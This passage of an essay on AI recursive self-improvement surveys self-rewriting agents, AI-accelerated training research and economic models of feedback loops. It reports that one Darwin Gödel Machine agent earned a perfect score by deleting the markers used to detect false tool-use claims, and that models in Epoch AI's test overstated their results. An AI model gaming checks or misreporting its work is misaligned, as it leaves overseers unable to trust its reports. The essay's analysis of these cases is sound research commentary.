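| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With these instructions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average GitHub project. The code started out much better, but it generally still got worse from stage to stage, and it didn't pass more tests. Tidier code should have helped if erosion had been the main reason the agents failed, so they were probably failing for other reasons. Trivedi and Schmitt also found that tidy code made the work cheaper but not more successful. Erosion might matter more over hundreds of changes, but these projects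 had at most eight stages.

Newer models don't always write tidier code. With standard instructions, average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. Models may be able to write more maintainable code, but this seems to depend on whether their developers train them to do so.

Hanson's prediction is about half right so far. AI agents do tend to write a lot of new, repetitive code that gets worse as they extend it, but their code is no more modular than human code. They often put everything in a few large functions.

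### Is it cheaper to rewrite?

Faster rot matters less if AI also makes it cheap to clean up code or start again. A simple model shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that each change to a program takes *g* hours longer than the one before, because of rot, and that rewriting the program takes *R* hours and removes all the rot. If developers rewrite the program after every *n* changes, rot and rewriting together add about

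$$\frac{gn}{2} + \frac{R}{n}$$

hours to the average change. The best choice of *n* is √(2*R*/*g*), which brings the extra time down to √(2*Rg*).

For example, suppose *g* is 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, and a rewrite takes 400 hours. Developers should then rewrite the program every 200 changes, and the average change takes an extra 4 hours. Now suppose AI makes the code rot five times as fast but cuts the time for a rewrite to 4 hours. Developers should then rewrite it about every nine changes, and the extra time falls to about 54 minutes. AI-written code could therefore rot much faster than human code and still be easier to keep improving, as long as rewrite time falls by a larger factor than the speed of rot increases.

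Whether rewriting has become that easy depends on the kind of software. Decompiled games suggest that AI can reproduce a very large program with little effort when it can compare each attempt with an original. Proofs can also help. When Claude found bugs in the libraries it was verifying, it corrected some of them and wrote new proofs for the corrected code. A team with a full set of proofs could let an AI rewrite a library from scratch and know that the properties they cared about still held.

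Most software has no such complete description of what it should do. Developers might need to check that a new version still handles an important customer's unusual request that nobody wrote down. *R* has to include the effort of this checking, and people still do most of it. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes Fiona Chen and James Stratton's study of over 700 companies, with data up to March 2026. After the companies introduced coding agents, they produced 30 per cent more code, but the time from submitting a change to merging it into the software rose by 49 per cent. The number of tasks they completed didn't change significantly.

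The evidence on cleaning up existing code is mixed. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, agents removed between 72 and 88 per cent of the problems that an automatic checker had found in three real projects, without breaking the tests. But complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5 to 9 per cent, and the agents left some of the most complex code unchanged. They had been given a list of specific problems and weren't asked to redesign the programs, so they might have achieved more with a broader task. Borg and colleagues' results suggest that a broader task would be risky, because AI was most likely to break code when refactoring the files that most needed it.

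The weights of an AI model are also code written by code, and developers already treat them much as Hanson would expect. They can keep adjusting an old model for a while, but a new network design usually means training new weights from scratch. Retraining clears away the accumulated side effects of earlier adjustments, but it is far more expensive than running a compiler again. Completely rewriting the weights, which hold most of an AI's ability, is therefore still one of the most expensive ways to improve the AI.

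## How well AI systems improve AI software

AI agents have made the most progress in rewriting their own scaffolds. Improving the training code takes longer because testing each edit requires a training run. Inventing a new training method, which could produce much better weights, has been even harder.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody has built a practical one, because we can almost never prove in advance that a change to an AI system will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether each change helped instead of requiring a proof.

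Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but any agent can come up.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test runs and propose one new feature for itself.
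3. Have the parent write that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Its score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs and a way to review their own solutions.

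Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent did all the rewriting. The other had no archive, and each agent built on the most recent version. Both did worse than the full system. The first result suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements, which Yampolskiy requires of recursive self-improvement. The archive reduces the risk of a stall like Eurisko's, because an agent with a mediocre score may contain an idea that becomes useful several generations later.

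The gains are less impressive than they look, though. The weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet never changed, and Anthropic had already reported a score of 49 per cent for the same model in October 2024, using a very simple scaffold with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly recovered existing ability that a poor starting scaffold had kept the model from using.

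The system also couldn't change its own rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and it relied on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score is better at improving itself. Later systems relax these limits. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions another system, Hyperagents, in which agents can also edit the procedure for making edits. Even with a better search method, improving the scaffold can't raise the limit set by fixed weights.

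### Faster training code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can search for better versions of almost any program whose results a computer can score. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes the scoring function. Google's Gemini models then generate edits. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each edited program, and includes the best ones as examples in the prompts for the next round of edits.

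Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains Gemini. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made the routines that carry them out 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. It also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

Gemini had therefore helped to speed up its own training, but speeding up the same routines further wouldn't save much more time. Making a routine 23 per cent faster cuts its running time by about 19 per cent. If that saved 1 per cent of Gemini's training time, the routines must have taken up only about 5 per cent of it. Even if AlphaEvolve had made them instantaneous, training would have been only about 5 per cent shorter.

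Changes to the way a model learns can bring larger gains. In March 2026 Karpathy left an agent to edit the training code of a small model for about two days, and it found around 20 changes that lowered the loss. The changes were largely independent of one another, and their gains added up when he combined them, although Sculley and colleagues had warned that "changing anything changes everything" in machine learning. The gains also carried over to a larger model. Together the changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11 per cent.

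The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, allows a direct comparison between AI systems and people. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500.

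METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4 per cent. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people had already found most of the easy improvements. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original.

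The speedrun may still make AI look better at AI research than it is. METR (2026) warns that agents could do well on toy problems without being able to improve the highly tuned methods that leading companies use.

### New training methods

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had never seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they had prior knowledge of the human method.

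Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could answer a research question with no fixed score to aim for. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, which the agents couldn't have read, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors, who graded the results, rejected both of the agents' papers.

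Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, the agents could clearly write and run the software, so they struggled with other parts of research, such as choosing what to try and interpreting the results.

### AI research inside AI companies

Companies can give AI systems far more computing power than these tests allowed, and can have them work with staff who know what needs doing. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions the month before. According to The Decoder, the share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

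Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much in the third quarter. Anthropic warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

Claude does some of the planning as well. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

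None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and staff. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

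METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's speed-up to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's earlier pace counts as 1, the speed-up added 0.9, and AI would account for about 0.7 of that. Without AI's help, the pace would be about 1.2.

This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also pointed out that the index measures easily verified tasks, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

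AI speeds up individual employees at Anthropic much more than the company as a whole. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people had answered quickly in informal polls. But even if the figure were correct, the company could have only doubled its pace, because, as in Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up would still take as long as before.

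According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

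### A steep fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models on a private collection of code. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI's model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

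A loss of 0.91 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 2.5 possible next tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to guessing among about 2.1. METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and "only in a smaller part to automation". It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

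The earlier period was also unusually slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models still improved a lot in that time, but mainly because the company had learned to train them to reason after pretraining. A renewed effort on pretraining would therefore look like a sharp acceleration whether humans or AI did the research. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that changes in how the models divide text into tokens could distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

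Even if AI accounts for a smaller part of such a large increase, its contribution could be substantial. If the loss is falling seven times as fast, the increase is six times the old rate, so AI would need to account for only a sixth of it to add as much progress as all of OpenAI's pretraining research did before.

### Does each improvement make the next one harder?

Progress that speeds up won't necessarily keep speeding up. Whether it does depends on what Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which work like a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction grows if each split atom causes more than one other to split, and dies out if it causes fewer. Naam and Tomasik both tried to guess these returns for AI, Naam with a model and Tomasik by comparing the improver with the system. Economists are now trying to measure them.

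The *return to software research* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Efficiency means how little computing power a company needs to train a model of a given ability. In Forethought's growth equation, the return is *λ*/*β*. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when the return is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

In 2025, Forethought estimated the return at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence doesn't show whether it is above or below 1.

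Cunningham and colleagues use a simple calculation to estimate a return of about 1. Efficiency seems to have roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. But estimates of efficiency growth vary greatly between studies. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as one recent estimate suggests, the return is about 2.1. If it has grown only 1.5-fold a year, as another study found for small models, the return is about 0.4.

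AI doesn't do all the research yet, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much a better model adds to research effort. They multiply three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

*ε*₍R,C₎ measures how much research effort rises with AI ability, and *ε*₍C,A₎ measures how much ability rises with software efficiency. If the product of the two is above 1, progress speeds up even when a company adds no people or computers. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

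Judging from past models, *ε*₍C,A₎ appears to be about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. If the return is 1, this gain would have to double research effort to keep the process going. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would need to increase research effort by at least 15 per cent.

They then estimate how much each point has added to productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Even if that is true, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent.

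At 9 per cent per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 48 per cent, so each round of gains is smaller than the last. On these figures, doubling the people and computers in research would eventually produce about 2.3 doublings of efficiency, compared with one without this feedback. AI can therefore greatly speed up AI research without causing a runaway process.

The estimate may already be out of date. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a 12-fold gain in productivity, three times the April figure. If the company's models improved by fewer than about seven points between April and October, the reported gain per point would be above the threshold. But this calculation relies on the polls that METR considered very weak evidence, and engineers' productivity is only part of research effort. In a METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) conclude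 that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The computing bottleneck

Research on AI needs experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power on the final training runs of its models, and most of the rest on experiments. If AI researchers become plentiful but computing power remains scarce, the researchers may have to wait for results.

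A shortage of computers for experiments limits research less if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose a company gets a hundred times as much AI labour but no more computers for experiments. If labour and experiments start out equally important and can fully replace each other, research effort rises about 50-fold. If they can only partly replace each other, it might rise tenfold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimental computing, it doesn't rise at all.

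*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. One version of its model suggests that labour can replace computing power quite easily. The other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading models, suggests that labour can hardly replace it at all. There is not yet enough data to tell which version is right.

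Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's ability *C* depends on software efficiency *A* and training compute *T* as follows:

$$C = \min(A,T)\cdot T.$$

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles the model's ability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the company gets more computers. Algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this limit. But researchers may have focused on methods that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. If their supply had been fixed, they might have found different methods.

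METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

AI can also speed up some parts of training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then stalls on whatever AI can't improve. If two steps use equal amounts of computing power and AI cuts one of them to almost zero, total efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on that step adds almost nothing. The fast routines that AlphaEvolve found are a small example.

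### Simple, or easy to check?

The agents gained very little on the NanoGPT speedrun, even though it is one of the simplest problems in AI research, with a small model and a fixed goal. If simplicity made AI software easy to improve, agents should do best on the simplest programs and the simplest changes. But simple changes can be hard to think of, and some of the best human ideas have been simple. In October 2024 volunteers cut the speedrun's training time by 21 per cent with Muon, a new weight-update rule whose core takes only a few lines of code.

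AI has produced groundbreaking mathematics, where arguments can be extremely long and complicated but still checkable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Results in AI research fit this pattern. Agents have improved scaffolds, chip routines and training code when a program could score each attempt, but they failed on both open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

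In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam sees the same gap in how companies use AI. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers, and that forecasts based on them exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. In data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that the research tasks AI can handle are much shorter than those forecasts imply, and that the difference is growing.

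Besides a reliable automatic check, agents need enough room for improvement and the ability to make many attempts. Epoch AI could measure how well each new training method worked, but the models' methods still fell far short of the human one. The speedrun has an almost perfect check, but people had already found most of the easy improvements.

A poor check can also reward changes that don't improve an agent. In another experiment, the researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims, which hid the claims instead of preventing them.

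In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop behind rapid self-improvement requires only the abilities that help with AI research, so AI might not have to become good at open-ended work in general. It could improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and tuning its own training, and much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. Some of this narrow progress might later extend to other kinds of work, for example if an agent found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

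OpenAI's Pachocki thinks pretraining research could follow mathematics and see a rush of advances as soon as 2027, though he acknowledges that it relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Most proofs cost very little to check, but testing an idea for training a leading model may require a large and expensive run.
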